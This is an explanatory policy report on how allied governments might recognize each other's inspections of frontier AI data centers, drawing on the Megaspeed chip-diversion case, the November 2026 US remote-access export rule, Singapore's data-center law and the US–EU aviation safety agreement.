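# Mutual recognition of AI data-center inspections among allied governments

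## What an AI data-center inspection covers and what recognizing one means

Mutual recognition is a commitment by states to accept each other's inspection or certification results. Governments already practice it, to varying degrees, for aircraft, drug factories and IT security products. Officials in one country act on the findings of another country's inspectors without repeating the inspection. The same approach could apply to frontier AI data centers, the facilities with enough advanced AI chips to train or run the most capable AI models. A government may depend on a facility in an ally's territory, or may have let its companies export the chips inside it. Either way, it will want proof that the facility is secure and that its users keep their promises. It can send its own inspectors or rely on the ally's assurances, which it can do in several quite different ways.

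### Inside a frontier AI data center

A frontier AI data center is a large industrial building filled with racks of servers. The servers contain AI chips, the specialized processors that do the arithmetic behind AI models. Developers use clusters of hundreds of thousands of these chips, according to *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, a study from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank. Such a site needs a lot of electricity, often gigawatts, and elaborate cooling, so an attacker can stop the computing without touching the chips by disabling the transformers or the cooling plant.

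The chips in a data center are expensive, but the model weights may be worth more. Weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model, and anyone who copies them has the model. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) also lists training data and proprietary software as valuable assets. Foreign intelligence services, non-state groups and insiders might try to steal any of these assets, sabotage the site, or keep covert access to it.

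A data center's operator runs the facility, and tenants rent space or computing power from the operator. The data center is subject to the law of the host state, the state where it stands. The operator's home government can also claim jurisdiction, since international law lets a state exercise jurisdiction over its own companies abroad. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 775 data center projects outside the United States and found that American companies operated 18% of them, but 48% by investment value, a rough stand-in for computing capacity. This is a first estimate, since data collection stopped in the third quarter of 2024 and the researchers could not identify an operator for projects worth 36% of the total. Even so, a large facility abroad will often answer to two governments, not counting its tenants' governments.

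Suppose an American company operates a data center with 100,000 AI chips in Alberta, which makes Canada the host state. A British AI developer rents most of the data center and keeps its model weights there. The British government worries about the weights, and the US government wants to know that the American-designed chips stay there and serve permitted customers.

### What an inspector would check

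An inspector could visit the Alberta site to check whether it is secure against theft and sabotage, whether the chips are in place and serve only permitted customers, or whether the computing stays within agreed safety limits. Each check needs different evidence, and some of that evidence goes out of date much faster than the rest.

A security inspection starts with the fence, gates, doors, cameras and the log of who entered which room. The inspector then looks at how the operator screens staff and contractors, how it vets incoming hardware, which network connections lead out of the building, and which machines can access the model weights. It also matters which attackers the site should withstand. RAND, a US research institute, grades protection from Security Level 1 (against amateurs) to Security Level 5 (against the most capable states).

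Contractors deserve close attention in an inspection. *The Global Data Center Boom Is a Gift to Spies* (Shah and Feldman, 2026) describes the risks of colocation, in which several companies lease racks in one building. Colocation accounts for more than 90 percent of public data centers and about a fifth of the world's computing capacity. An American developer could be training a model inches from a Chinese tenant's servers. Short-term local contractors constantly swap servers in these buildings, and a technician with regular access can plant a device or fit an altered part without hacking anything. Software is another risk, because flaws in virtualization, which lets several customers share one machine, sometimes allow one tenant to see into another's environment.

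Some security findings therefore go out of date faster than others. A wall that was thick enough in spring is still thick enough in autumn, but the contractors may change from month to month and the hardware from day to day, and a newly discovered software flaw can invalidate a clean result overnight. Inspectors can do little about some dangers, such as military attacks. On March 1, 2026, Iranian drones damaged three Amazon Web Services facilities in the Middle East, and Brookings warns that no negotiated agreement with a host state can guarantee the physical safety of the machines.

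In a chip inspection, the inspector counts the chips and compares the count, and ideally the serial numbers, with the purchase and export records. Because a count may be wrong by the following night, Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, would add security cameras so that declared chips cannot leave unnoticed. Brookings points out that Nvidia's H100 and H200 are portable enough to smuggle, while products such as the Cerebras WSE-3 are much harder to steal. In principle, a chip could also report its own location by exchanging timed signals with servers around the world. But a thief who extracted the chip's private key could fake its location, and Scher and Thiergart think chips would probably need better protection against tampering first.

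Inspectors also need to know who uses the chips, because customers rent computing power remotely. Knowing where a chip sits "answers only half the question", Jacob Helberg, the US Under Secretary of State for Economic Affairs, said in Garekar's report *US sees Singapore as setting the standard for AI data centres* (2026); the other half is who can use it from the other side of the world. To find out, an inspector needs customer records showing who signed the contract, who owns that company, who pays, and where the logins come from. These records become outdated when a new customer signs up or an old one resells its capacity, and they may also be in poor order. The US Commerce Department proposed in 2024 that American cloud providers verify who uses their servers to train AI models, much as banks verify their customers, but Shah and Feldman regard that effort as effectively dead.

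A workload inspection is the hardest of the three. Suppose the allies have agreed to allow training runs above a certain amount of computing only with extra safeguards. Scher and Thiergart describe a method called compute accounting, in which the operator keeps a register of what its chips did. The inspector checks that the register is true, then works out whether the unexplained chip-hours are enough to have hidden a forbidden run. At the Alberta site, 100,000 chips running around the clock for 30 days make 72 million chip-hours. If the inspector confirms jobs that used 68 million, the remaining 4 million are too few for a run above the limit that would take 20 million. But five such months leave 20 million unexplained, enough for a run above the limit, and a determined developer could also spread a run across several sites.

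To check the register, the inspector could rerun some of the declared jobs in a data center that both sides trust and compare the results. Monitoring the site's power consumption is less intrusive, but Scher and Thiergart expect that it would be hard to use it to distinguish kinds of jobs when the operator is trying to cheat. They were writing about rivals such as the United States and China, and they judged most of their methods to be years from ready. They also argue that physical access can often make up for missing technology, and allies should find that access easier to grant than rivals would.

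A workload finding covers only the period in the logs, not later jobs. Staying under a training limit does not make a model safe. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* states that current techniques cannot reliably verify a frontier model's inner workings to an outside party. Outsiders can check, now or soon, how much computing there is, where it is, how the operator divides it between training and use, and whether the developer followed its declared safety tests.

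### Degrees of acceptance

If a Canadian inspectorate for AI data centers, hypothetical like the Alberta site, examined that site, the British government could use its work to five different degrees.

At a minimum, governments can share their inspection reports. Canada, for example, would send its findings to Britain, which would still send its own inspectors. They would already know that, say, the contractor screening looked weak, so their visit might be shorter and better focused.

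In a joint inspection, British and Canadian officials visit the site together, so the operator hosts one inspection instead of two. Both teams see the same racks and logs, and each government draws its own conclusion. The British do not need to put much trust in Canadian competence, because their own officials took part.

Reliance begins when the British use the Canadian findings as evidence for their own decision instead of inspecting the site themselves. They might accept that the fence and the staff vetting are sound, ask for more detail about the network, and still decide that the site is not secure enough for the developer's newest model weights. Reliance can be one-way, and the British can end it at any time.

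Recognizing the results of inspections against a common standard removes most of that freedom. Canada and Britain first agree on a single list of requirements. When a Canadian inspector certifies that the Alberta site meets them, the British government has to treat the certificate as if its own inspectors had issued it. The recognition is mutual if Canada has to accept British certificates in the same way. No government is likely to agree to this without checking that it can trust the other's inspections. The British would want peer assessment, in which their examiners watch Canadian inspectors at work. They would also want a safeguard clause, a treaty term that lets a state refuse a result or inspect for itself in stated circumstances, such as after a theft.

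Equivalence does not require a common list of rules. For example, Canada might require a government clearance for every contractor who enters the server halls, while Britain might admit uncleared contractors if two vetted employees escort them. If British officials study both sets of rules and find that they achieve the same level of protection, Britain would accept a site that satisfies the Canadian rules as satisfying its own. The relying state, the one that accepts another's result in place of its own, has to do the most under equivalence. It has to trust both the foreign inspectors and the foreign rules, and reassess whether the rules are equivalent whenever either side amends them.

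Some findings go out of date quickly, which complicates the upper end of this scale. A Canadian certificate for the walls and vetting procedures could reasonably hold for a year, but one for the chip count would describe only a single day. For recognition of a chip or workload inspection to be useful, the British would have to accept the cameras and registers that Canada continues to use between visits, and the people who check them.

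### Why governments might want recognition, and why they might refuse

The obvious complaint about separate national inspections is that they duplicate work. If Canada, Britain and the United States each sent a team to a data center in Alberta every quarter for each of the three kinds of inspection, the operator would receive 36 visits a year, compared with 12 if Canada inspected on behalf of all three.

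Each visit also takes the time of inspectors who are hard to find, since they must understand server hardware, network security and AI training well enough to notice when an operator is hiding something. The UN Scientific Advisory Board hints at this shortage when it says that one advantage of checks built into the hardware is that they do not depend on an auditor's capacity to oversee ever larger and more numerous uses of AI. Allies could also stretch that capacity by pooling their inspectors.

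Confidentiality is also a concern. Everyone who enters learns something about the site, so a developer would rather open its logs to one team than to three. The UN board describes a tradeoff between transparency and security, in which even basic facts such as location or computing capacity can reveal other sensitive information.

One problem with that argument is that the single team would normally belong to the host state. Brookings notes that governments may have legal powers to make companies disclose data or change their operations, and that even close allies have their own legal and intelligence frameworks, which do not always fit American interests. A Canadian inspector who learns exactly which machines can reach the British developer's weights has learned what a Canadian intelligence officer would need to know. A treaty could forbid the inspector to share this information, but the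 British would have trouble finding out whether the inspector had obeyed.

Governments may also refuse recognition because they remain responsible for the consequences. If somebody steals the weights from Alberta, British ministers will have to explain it to Parliament, whoever signed the certificate. Host states have a similar objection. AsiaOne's *Singapore can shape standard for trusted AI data centres* (2026) reports that Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, said in November 2026 that his country was not there to enforce other countries' export controls, but would make sure businesses there complied with them. A host state that takes this view may be willing to admit foreign officials but not to carry out inspections for them.

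Partners with weak inspections are a further risk, which grows with each new member. The UN board observes that developers can get around some checks by renting capacity in another jurisdiction. Under a recognition agreement, an operator could build where inspectors are most lenient and use the certificate in every other member state. The host government may also have an interest in leniency. Brookings describes governments competing for these facilities with subsidies and quick permits, and an inspectorate that serves such a government will be reluctant to fail the country's largest investor. Peer assessment exists to catch lax inspections. It does much less to prevent spying, because training can make a careless inspector more careful without changing which government the inspector works for.

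Recognition also depends on whether there is an inspectorate to recognize. Almost three-quarters of the world's advanced AI computing clusters were in the United States as of May 2025, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), so for most allies recognition would chiefly mean accepting American inspections. Yet *Securing U.S. AI Infrastructure* (American Security Project, June 2026) finds that no federal agency is responsible for analyzing new risks to data centers and coordinating with the industry, because the US government has not designated data centers as critical infrastructure. This leaves allies unsure whose approval they would be accepting, although it does not necessarily mean that the US has no inspectors.

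### Whether any agreement exists

As of early December 2026, there was no known agreement among governments to recognize each other's inspections of AI data centers. The closest allied pact is the San Francisco Declaration of November 2026, part of the Pax Silica initiative. It aims to protect sensitive AI technology from unauthorized transfer or misuse. *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology* (Combs, 2026) lists the signatories as the United States, Australia, India, Israel, Japan, South Korea, Qatar, Singapore, the United Arab Emirates and the United Kingdom. According to Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* (2026), the declaration provides for five working groups to coordinate the protection of strategic technologies and critical infrastructure, and imposes no immediate trade restrictions.

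Other pieces have only been proposed or offered. The Carnegie Endowment has proposed that democracies adopt common transparency and incident-reporting standards and do joint security research on frontier AI. Garekar reported that Helberg said on December 1 that the United States wants Singapore "to shape the standard for trusted AI data centres". Governments would need a common standard before they could recognize each other's inspection results. Singapore has also offered to facilitate American checks on how companies there use advanced chips, though the Americans would still do the checking themselves.

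## United States checks on AI chips in Singapore

In June 2025, American officials inspected AI chips in Singapore with the help of local law enforcement. The inspection was an end-use check, in which officials of an exporting state confirm where controlled goods are and who uses them. The Americans visited Megaspeed, a Singapore-based cloud company that buys Nvidia chips and rents out computing power, because they suspected that some of its chips were going to unauthorized users. Singapore was also investigating Megaspeed under its own laws, and the two governments have continued their separate investigations.

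### Two investigations of one company

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China. Companies in Southeast Asia could still buy the chips and could pass them on. The US Commerce Department opened an investigation of Megaspeed in 2024 after noticing activity it considered suspicious, according to a joint statement by the Departments of Commerce and Justice (2026).

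In February 2025, the Singapore Police Force and Singapore Customs began an independent inquiry into several companies, including Megaspeed. *S'pore can facilitate US checks on AI chip use* (Tham, 2026) reports that they were looking for false declarations in the purchase of servers. The United States, by contrast, wanted to know where the chips had gone, and Singapore does not enforce American export controls.

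The police found insufficient evidence that Megaspeed's former chief executive had committed offenses related to the suspected false declarations. They warned her for giving them inaccurate information that played down her role, according to The Straits Times' *US releases details of Megaspeed probe, says investigation began in 2024* (2026). Investigations of the company and six other people continue. Even if Singapore cleared all of them, the United States would still not know whether the chips were where they should be, because a buyer can fill in every form truthfully and resell the servers later.

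### The check of June 2025

In May 2025, Commerce Department investigators asked Nvidia for its records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed. In June, agents from the department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers US export controls, visited Megaspeed with Singaporean law enforcement officials and interviewed its chief executive. According to Tham, they examined goods and documents and checked compliance with the permitted end use. This visit comes closest to a joint inspection. The Americans needed Singapore's consent because foreign agents have no power of their own to search a building there.

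The joint statement does not give the findings, but it mentions that the Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal investigation, so the visit evidently did not settle the matter. Megaspeed has said that it cooperated with the US inspections. It has also hired an American law firm to lead a "comprehensive census" of its chips, according to CNA's *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections* (2026).

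*Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban* (Stanciuc, 2026) summarizes what else emerged over the following year, mostly from Bloomberg's reporting. Nvidia says that it stopped all sales to Megaspeed in June 2025, apart from parts and replacement components that the Commerce Department later allowed. Yet Malaysian trade records show that Megaspeed imported at least 17,544 of Nvidia's GB300 chips in November 2025. Their supplier is unclear. The June check could not have revealed these chips because they arrived five months later. They also arrived in Malaysia, where the Singapore police have no authority. A certificate from Singapore would likewise not have covered chips that arrived later or went to Malaysia.

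Bloomberg also found that Nvidia had told US officials that Megaspeed bought 50,000 fewer chips through Nvidia's hardware partners than it did. An inspector using a list with the same gap could find every chip on it and still not know about the other 50,000.

Nvidia had also been making its own checks. In mid-November 2025 it told Bloomberg that its inventory checks had found everything in place. In December it told Bloomberg that it had checked more warehouses holding the missing hardware, but it did not say how many chips it found there. Nvidia told US officials that it had visited eight data center operators, but two of them said they had no Megaspeed hardware. Nvidia declined to comment on the discrepancy.

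Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told US senators in December 2026 that his teams had visited Megaspeed's data centers in Malaysia and reported no evidence of diversion, according to IANS's *Nvidia halted Megaspeed sales after chip checks* (2026). Some of the equipment was uninstalled and still in boxes. Nvidia's lawyer stopped shipments after learning that Megaspeed seemed unwilling to let the team inspect some of the boxes. When a customer refuses an inspection, a supplier can do little more than stop selling. Police with a warrant could open the boxes, which is a good reason for American agents to want the host country's officers with them.

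None of this proves that Megaspeed sent chips to China. Senator Elizabeth Warren cited reports that chips supplied to the company had turned up in Shanghai. Huang testified that he had not believed Megaspeed was diverting chips, and the company maintains that its business is lawful.

### The blacklisting

On November 23, 2026, the Commerce Department moved to add Megaspeed and six related companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand to its Entity List. Anyone who wants to send controlled American goods to a listed company needs an additional license, which the department will probably refuse. The department cited a risk of diversion (Wong, 2026, *S'pore working with US on chip export enforcement as Megaspeed probe continues*). It could act before Singapore finished its investigation because a risk is much easier to establish than a crime.

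A few hours later, Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, said that Singapore was still working with the Americans to identify the end users of Megaspeed's chips, and that it lacked full information about where the chips ended up. Asked whether the United States had helped enough, he replied, "We did ask for some information. Not all of it was forthcoming."

His complaint matters because a host state can only look for chips it knows about, and Nvidia's sales records were in American hands. To rely on a Singaporean count, US officials would first have to give Singapore those records and perhaps some of the intelligence behind their suspicions. They may have good reasons to withhold material during a criminal investigation, but the count would then be less useful to them.

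### The rule of November 2026

A week before the blacklisting, the US government changed the rules for everyone with the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). It is an interim final rule, so it took effect on November 19 and remains in force while the agency collects comments.

Under the rule, exporters need a license to send advanced AI chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil, which the Bureau believes present "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion". The Commerce Secretary can add more countries after consulting other officials. The rule also covers people who use the chips from abroad. Exporters now need a license when they know that a data center, anywhere in the world, will use the chips to provide a significant volume of computing power to restricted customers. These are companies with headquarters, or an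 ultimate parent, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China.

This second requirement closed a large gap. In 2009 the Bureau had concluded that the export regulations did not cover providing computing power through the cloud, and it confirmed this view in 2014. US export controls therefore did not stop a data center in Singapore from renting chips to a Chinese company that could not have imported them, as the law firm Wiley Rein explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). At the time of the Megaspeed check, an inspector mainly had to confirm that every chip was in its rack, but now the inspector would also have to study the data center's customers.

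"Significant" means more than 12,000,000 units of total processing performance. A chip's total processing performance is its speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it processes. Nvidia's H100 has just under 16,000 units, so the threshold is equivalent to about 760 H100s. If the hypothetical Alberta data center had 100,000 H100s, it could cross the threshold by renting less than 1% of them to a restricted Chinese customer.

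Inspectors would face several difficulties in verifying compliance. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes that the threshold also applies across "linked data centers", facilities networked to share resources and balance workloads as one, so a visit to one building may show only part of the relevant computing. The rule also covers later changes of use, so a data center with no restricted customers in January may need a license in March. The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose products for online shoppers. If an operator relies on that exemption to rent 2,000 chips to a Chinese retailer, verifying compliance requires a workload inspection to find out what the retailer is running on them.

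Companies have to do most of this work. Exporters and data centers must investigate their customers, including any direct or indirect ownership by companies in the restricted countries. Data centers that were already providing significant computing power to restricted customers have until February 17, 2027, 90 days after the effective date, to obtain a license if they want to continue.

### An exclusion based on nationality

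Chips going to American companies are exempt from the license requirement for the five countries if whoever exports, re-exports or transfers them reports the transaction. A company counts as American if it or its ultimate parent is headquartered in the United States.

A supplier can send AI chips to an American company's data center in Singapore without a license, as long as it files the required reports, but needs a license to send the same chips to a Singaporean company's data center. This is true even if both data centers have the same guards and locks, and regardless of how well Singapore inspects data centers or whether it inspects them at all.

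There is a reasonable case for this approach. American authorities can question an American parent company, demand its records and punish it at home without another government's help, and they also get some information from the reports. The exclusion does not cover the control on remote access, which applies wherever a data center is located, so an American company would gain little from the exclusion if it rented thousands of chips to a restricted customer without a license.

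Still, a company's nationality is weak evidence of what happens inside its building. Both data centers on the street face much the same risks from local contractors and from customers who resell computing power. An inspection could detect some of these risks.

Under the rule, the host government's conduct matters mainly when it is bad. The Bureau intends to monitor countries that tolerate evasion, and it lists possible consequences such as import restrictions, new license requirements and a lower status in the US export control system. Governments therefore have a reason to act against smugglers, but much less reason to pay for skilled inspectors, because the rule gives inspectors' findings no formal weight.

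### Singapore's offer and the "trusted" data center

Singapore's prime minister responded on November 17 by offering to facilitate American checks on companies there. He was mostly concerned about the chips that companies in Singapore use, which are a small part of the trade. Tham cites 2025 statistics in which Singapore accounted for 22% of Nvidia's global revenue from chip sales, although only 1% of the chips are used in the country. Sellers record most of the sales in Singapore but ship the chips straight to other countries. Even excellent Singaporean inspectors would never see those chips, so the Americans would need help from Malaysia, Thailand or wherever the chips ended up.

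On the same day, Josephine Teo, Singapore's minister for digital development, met Jeffrey Kessler, the US under secretary of commerce responsible for export controls. They agreed to follow up on practical arrangements that would give users in Singapore continued "trusted access" to advanced American technology. The agreement did not include an inspection scheme. A week later, the prime minister described one goal of the talks as "a mechanism where America can do its own enforcement". Among the degrees of acceptance, such a mechanism would count as access and information sharing, well short of reliance.

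On December 1, Jacob Helberg said the United States wanted Singapore to shape the standard for trusted AI data centers. Two weeks earlier, the Commerce Department had put Singapore on a list of risky destinations. The two positions can both be sincere, since a trading hub may attract smugglers while its government cooperates fully, and Helberg warmly praised Singapore's cooperation. But he works for the State Department, and Garekar reports that he described export controls as the Commerce Department's responsibility. His statement does not exempt anyone from a license. He also did not say what a data center would have to prove to count as trusted, or who would check it.

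### What Singapore's own law would check

Singapore already has the beginnings of a standard for data centers, though the government wrote it for another purpose. Parliament passed the Digital Infrastructure Bill on October 7, 2026, after a debate largely about outages, energy and competitiveness. Many digital services depend on the same few facilities, and the government wants them to keep running through fires, floods, power cuts and cyberattacks.

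*Major data centres to meet strict security, resilience rules* (Lee, 2026) describes the two licenses that the law creates. A data center needs a foundational digital infrastructure license if its essential computing equipment requires at least 10 megawatts of power. Cloud providers need the same license if their average annual revenue from users in Singapore exceeds S$100 million over three years. About two-thirds of Singapore's roughly 70 data centers cross one of these thresholds. License holders must protect their services physically and against cyberattacks, plan for continuity and disaster recovery, and report certain incidents to the regulator, the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA). A separate data center license, which starts at 3 megawatts, covers energy efficiency. IMDA can fine companies up to S$1 million or 10% of their turnover in Singapore. The government is still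 working out the detailed requirements, which will appear in subsidiary legislation and codes of practice.

If IMDA established that a site controlled its entrances, protected its networks and reported break-ins promptly, a US official could use those findings as evidence about the risk of theft. How useful they were would depend on what the codes of practice covered, since a facility that can recover quickly from a flood may still be unable to keep a foreign intelligence service away from the model weights.

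The duties in the law do not cover the main things the United States wants to know, such as the serial numbers of the chips and the ultimate owner of the company that rents them. A resilience regulator is concerned with whether a data center will keep running and has no particular need for this information. If a Chinese developer rented 5,000 H100s in Singapore through a local subsidiary, the data center could satisfy every resilience requirement, but the operator would still need an American license for the arrangement.

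The thresholds do not match either. A server with eight H100s draws about 10 kilowatts at most, so the 760 chips that reach the American threshold would need roughly 1 megawatt. A small data center could therefore reach the American threshold while serving a restricted customer and remain well below both of Singapore's power thresholds. Newer chips do more computing per watt, which widens the gap.

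Singapore could close much of this gap by adding chip registers and customer checks to its codes, or by passing a separate law. Either step would be awkward for a government that insists it does not enforce other countries' export controls. The government could perhaps justify the checks as protecting Singapore's reputation, the reason its leaders already give for acting against companies that misuse the country as a conduit. During the debate, some members of parliament worried that even the present requirements might drive investment to regional rivals.

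### The Validated End User program

The United States has tried to define which data centers abroad it could trust. In October 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization* created a program for data centers in specified countries. The US government would examine an operator once, and suppliers could then send it chips without a license for each shipment.

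In January 2025 the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule divided the program in two. Companies headquartered in the United States or 18 allied countries could apply for universal status, which covered data centers in many countries, according to Trade Compliance Resource Hub's *U.S. Tightens Controls on Advanced Computing Chips and Global AI Diffusion* (2025). Singapore was not one of the 18, but its companies could apply for national status, which was open to companies from most other countries. Nationality still limited a company's options, but a Singaporean operator could earn approval by proving that its facilities were secure.

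The Bureau of Industry and Security's published conditions required an operator to account for its chips at each facility twice a year, including any it had lost, moved or resold. The operator had to keep records for five years, produce them on request, "whether through an end use check or otherwise", and cooperate when the Bureau audited its records and facilities. Each year an outside assessor had to confirm that the operator's data centers met US security standards. The assessor could be a private company, but it needed accreditation under a US government program. An operator that broke the conditions could lose its status everywhere.

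These checks would have caught some of the problems in the Megaspeed case. If every facility had reported its chips twice a year, 17,544 new chips should have appeared in the next report, and auditors could have compared that report with trade records. An operator that refused to open its boxes would have risked losing its whole supply. But the operator would have written the reports itself, so their value would have depended on how often somebody came to check.

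The host government had a smaller role. A company could get national status only if its government had an arrangement with the United States, and it could lose that status if either government ended the arrangement. The conditions did not specify what the arrangement had to contain. It might have included assurances about access for American officials or action against smugglers, but the United States would still have controlled the audits, the assessors and the final decision.

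The AI Diffusion Rule created universal and national status. The Bureau announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce that rule, and the November 2026 rule formally rescinded it. The original program came from a separate regulation in October 2024, so the rescission did not necessarily end it, but it is unclear whether the Bureau still approves data centers under it. The certain way for a Singaporean operator to get American chips today is through a supplier with an export license.

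## The US–EU aviation safety agreement

American and European aviation regulators rely on each other far more than the governments checking AI chips in Singapore do. A Portuguese inspector can examine a repair shop in Porto, and the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) will normally certify the shop to work on American aircraft without sending its own inspector. The legal basis is an agreement that the United States and the European Community (since replaced by the European Union) signed on June 30, 2008. It entered into force on May 1, 2011 (European Union, 2018). One annex covers aircraft designs. Another covers repair stations, the workshops and hangars where mechanics maintain aircraft. Repair stations are the closer match to data centers because an inspector has to visit them.

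### What the two sides promised

The FAA acts for the United States under the agreement, and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) acts for the EU, although the member states' own aviation authorities inspect most of the repair stations. The main text, the FAA's *Agreement between the United States of America and the European Community*, obliges each side to accept the other's findings and approvals on the terms in the annexes. This mutual recognition is limited, because neither side has to accept the other's rules unless an annex provides for it.

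Both governments also kept a very broad safeguard clause. Each can choose its own level of safety and change its rules even if the other objects. Each can also act immediately against a danger, as long as it informs the other within 15 days.

Ordinary disagreements take longer. The two regulators first try to settle them, then refer any they can't settle to the Bilateral Oversight Board, where each side has one vote and decisions require consensus. If the talks fail, either government can stop accepting the disputed findings after giving 30 days' written notice with its reasons. Approvals from before the suspension stay valid. Either government can also leave the agreement on 60 days' notice.

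The agreement also protects trade secrets. Unless the law requires disclosure, a government may show a company's restricted information only to its own employees, or to others with the owner's written consent.

### How a design gets approved on the other side

A new aircraft design first needs approval from the regulator in the designer's home territory. For approvals that will benefit from the agreement, the FAA accepts applications only from designers in the United States and EASA only from designers in the EU, so a company cannot choose the more lenient regulator. The second regulator then accepts the approval outright or gives it a streamlined or technical review. The design annex, which EASA publishes, contains the principles, and the Technical Implementation Procedures contain the details. The FAA's *US-EU Safety Agreement* page lists Revision 7 of the procedures, with an amendment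 effective June 10, 2025, as the latest version.

Outright acceptance applies to most parts, repair designs and smaller design changes. If the FAA approves an American company's design for repairing a cracked cabin panel, for example, a European airline can use the repair without anyone applying to EASA, because the two regulators consider their systems for such approvals similar enough.

Bigger changes need a certificate from the second regulator, through a process called validation. For "basic" projects, validation is streamlined, and the second regulator issues its certificate based on the first one's approval, without a technical review. AviTrader (2017) reported that the two agencies introduced this route in Revision 6 of the procedures, which they signed in September 2017.

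If the project is "non-basic", the second regulator's engineers review the design themselves, but the annex requires them to use the first regulator's tests and evaluations as far as practicable. According to Sassofia (2026), an aviation training company, a risk assessment determines how deeply EASA gets involved.

A safety emphasis item, which is a subject that the second regulator has singled out for extra attention, can trigger a technical review. EASA's *Large Aeroplanes Safety Emphasis Items list* includes multicore processors and aircraft running off the runway. A project that affects any item in the first part of the list is automatically non-basic. The FAA's *Safety Emphasis Item (SEI) List* covers European aircraft. At one point the FAA added new or unusual materials and manufacturing processes to it. The FAA has also removed items that duplicated other criteria for classifying a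 project as non-basic.

The agreement treats factories more simply than designs. The importing regulator relies on the exporting regulator's oversight of the manufacturer instead of issuing its own production approval. Each new aircraft arrives with a certificate that it matches the design the importing regulator approved and is safe to fly. The regulators therefore reserve most of their own scrutiny for designs with new features, where the first regulator's experience helps least.

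### A repair station inspection

Suppose the shop in Porto overhauls engines for European airlines and wants American customers. It already has an EU maintenance approval from the Portuguese aviation authority. It also needs an FAA certificate to work on American aircraft, and the FAA's *Annex 2 Maintenance* describes how to get one.

The shop applies through the Portuguese authority and explains why it needs the certificate. It also writes an English supplement to its manual describing how it will meet American requirements. Once the Portuguese authority approves the supplement, the FAA treats it as accepted. Portuguese inspectors then audit the shop and send the FAA their report with a signed recommendation, and the FAA issues the certificate. The FAA can still refuse, and the certificate can cover only the kinds of work included in the shop's EU approval. The shop must renew the certificate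 after 12 months and then every 24 months, each time with a Portuguese recommendation.

The Portuguese inspectors do not need to learn the whole American rulebook. The FAA and EASA compared their maintenance rules and found that most of them matched. In effect, the two governments treat the matching rules as equivalent and have the local inspector check the significant differences, which they list as "special conditions". There are 12 on the American side. For example, the shop must report defects and suspected unapproved parts to the FAA and use FAA-approved data for major repairs. Supervisors, and the employees who release aircraft or parts for service, must be able to read, write and understand English.

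FAA inspectors likewise check American repair stations on EASA's behalf. They check, among other things, whether stations train staff in human factors, such as fatigue, and have covered hangars for major maintenance. About 1,500 American stations had EASA certification in 2021, according to Aviation Week's *March Brings New EASA-FAA Maintenance Annex Guidance*.

The regulators have to update the special conditions as their rules diverge. In February 2025 the Oversight Board added a requirement that American stations with EASA approval run a safety management system, a formal routine for finding hazards and reducing risks. The change came with new joint guidance, which took effect on October 10 (FAA, 2025). This one condition therefore took eight months to go from the board's decision to a working requirement.

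### Sampling visits

The FAA also needs to know whether the Portuguese inspectors do their job well. According to FAA and EASA's *Maintenance Annex Guidance* (2024), the FAA draws up a schedule of sampling visits each year based on risk. A country is more likely to get a visit if it has many FAA-certified stations, if the FAA has received reports of violations there, or if an earlier visit went badly. (EASA says a newer edition of the guidance came into force in October 2025.)

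The visit starts at the authority's offices. The FAA team reads the authority's inspection records, checks its inspectors' training and interviews some of them. The team also visits repair stations, preferably with the local inspector responsible for them. These station visits are a good test of the inspector, because if the team finds a defective procedure at the Porto shop, it can see whether the last Portuguese report mentioned it.

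The FAA leaves signed copies of its findings, and the authority should submit a plan to correct its own failings within 90 days. Problems at a repair station fall into two levels. A Level 1 finding is a significant violation that seriously affects flight safety, and the local authority must immediately suspend, limit or revoke the station's approval. A Level 2 finding is a violation that could affect safety, and the station normally gets up to three months to correct it. The Portuguese authority follows up with the station in both cases, but the FAA can still take enforcement action itself.

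EASA audits the national authorities too, and FAA officials can attend as observers. EASA also sends teams, usually of two inspectors, to FAA offices and American repair stations. The Americans therefore undergo the same kind of examination they ask of the Europeans, which probably makes it easier for both to accept. Either regulator can inspect independently if there is a specific safety concern.

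### How a country joins or drops out

An EU member state's aviation authority can inspect for the FAA only after showing that it has the legal powers, qualified staff, training, records and active inspection program to do the job. EU membership alone is not enough. Drug inspectorates must meet a similar requirement under a separate US–EU agreement.

The authority applies to EASA, which reviews its record and sends it a questionnaire. EASA then conducts an initial inspection, which the FAA may observe, checks that the authority's staff have completed the training on American requirements, and sends the results to the FAA. After that, EASA reviews the first application the authority handles before the FAA sees it, and audits the authority again within two years of its first recommendation. The FAA therefore does not have to assess every country separately, but an error by EASA could let in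 a weak authority.

Removal is slower. If the FAA thinks an authority is no longer competent, the two sides first agree on a plan to fix the problem. If the authority misses the plan's deadline, the FAA can propose suspension to a joint maintenance board. If the board cannot agree within 90 days, the dispute goes to the Oversight Board. The FAA would then have to wait out the 30 days' notice that the main agreement requires. A contested suspension could therefore take at least 120 days from the proposal, plus the time already spent on the plan. The broad safeguard clause would let the FAA act against an immediate danger without waiting those four months.

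### What the auditors found

The best evidence on how this works in practice is a critical audit, *FAA Has Not Effectively Implemented Repair Station Oversight in the European Union* (2015). In it, the Office of Inspector General at the US Department of Transportation, the FAA's parent department, examined the system four years after it started. By then, authorities in 18 countries were inspecting 407 FAA-certified stations, about 86% of those in Europe. The FAA had handed over inspections of 219 of these, in 15 countries, by a deadline of May 1, 2013. Stations in France, Germany and Ireland were already covered by older agreements.

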